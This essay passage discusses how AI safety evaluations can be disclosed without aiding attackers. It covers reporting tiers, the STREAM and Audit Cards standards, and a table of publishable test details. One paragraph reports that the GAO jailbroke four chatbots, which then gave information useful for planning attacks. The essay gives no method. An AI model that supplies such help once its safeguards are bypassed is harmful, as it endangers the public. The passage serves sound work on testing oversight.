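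People who accept these reasons still disagree about what to do in doubtful cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, proposes three tiers for reporting biological safety tests: public, trusted experts only, and private. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that the information will do no harm, so doubtful details stay private. Canada's ISED starts from maximum transparency and asks evaluators to decide deliberately what to hold back, which favours publishing a doubtful detail unless someone can explain the danger.

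That choice matters much less for basic facts about how a test was run than for a description of an attack method or a detailed biology score, because those facts reveal almost nothing an attacker could use.

### What testers could publish safely

Several reporting standards already list such facts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere to write one of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under it, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the numbers of tasks and runs, and the time set aside to interpret the results before release. The report should also state which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability. That would settle what "serious" meant on the imaginary card. The standard covers how well people report a test, so a badly designed test could still meet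 it.

*Audit Cards* (2025) recommends disclosing the testers' expertise, access, time, computing resources, funding and conflicts of interest, and whether anyone independent reviewed their methods.

For government testing, five items would answer many of the questions that the table leaves open.

| Item | What readers would learn | Main objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Whether testers had days or weeks, and finished before launch | Could reveal a company's launch plans | Publish after release |
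| Access level | Whether safeguards could have hidden an ability | Could show thieves that an unprotected version exists | Give the level only; both governments already say they use such versions |
| Hours of staff work | How much effort a clean result reflects | Hours don't measure skill | Also give the testers' fields of expertise |
| Numbers of tasks and attempts | How much chance could explain | Few, if the tasks stay private | None needed |
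| Whether the developer edited the text | Whose judgement the reader is getting | Could embarrass a developer that only corrected errors | Separate factual corrections from other changes |

A government body can describe the limits of a dangerous test without describing how to repeat the attack, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, has recently done. In spring 2026 it secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It got past the safeguards of all four in under 12 hours of testing each and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO published the time limit and the companies' responses but withheld its prompts and methods. The GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had made too few attempts for statistical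 significance or for comparing the products. Unlike pre-release testers, it had no early access to lose, because the products were already public.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where American officials crash vehicles and share the results with the public. The comparison supports publishing results and basic test conditions, but not everything, because a jailbreak report may be directly useful to criminals, who would learn little from a crash test.

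When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that party. If the institute ran the test itself, someone else would need to review it, because readers want to check the institute's own claims. CAISI and UK AISI could review each other's tests, or METR could review both. The reviewer could confirm the dates, the version and the number of attempts without releasing any prompts.

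A stronger objection to disclosure is that testing is voluntary. If a published report said that testers had only three days, the developer might give them more time with its next model, or it might refuse them access. Anthropic let UK AISI publish a complaint about a compressed testing window, and later gave the institute another major model before release. This suggests that such disclosures don't necessarily end cooperation, at least with Anthropic. Developers that have never published UK AISI's findings might react differently.

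Confirming that a model went through a classified American review could mark it as worth stealing, which is a good reason to delay disclosure. That reason becomes weaker once the model is public and its abilities are widely known. Officials could still publish yearly totals and typical review times without naming models.

The US and UK belong to a network whose members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, where possible, repeatable, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members left open what information they should share. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the US government has declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information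 law.
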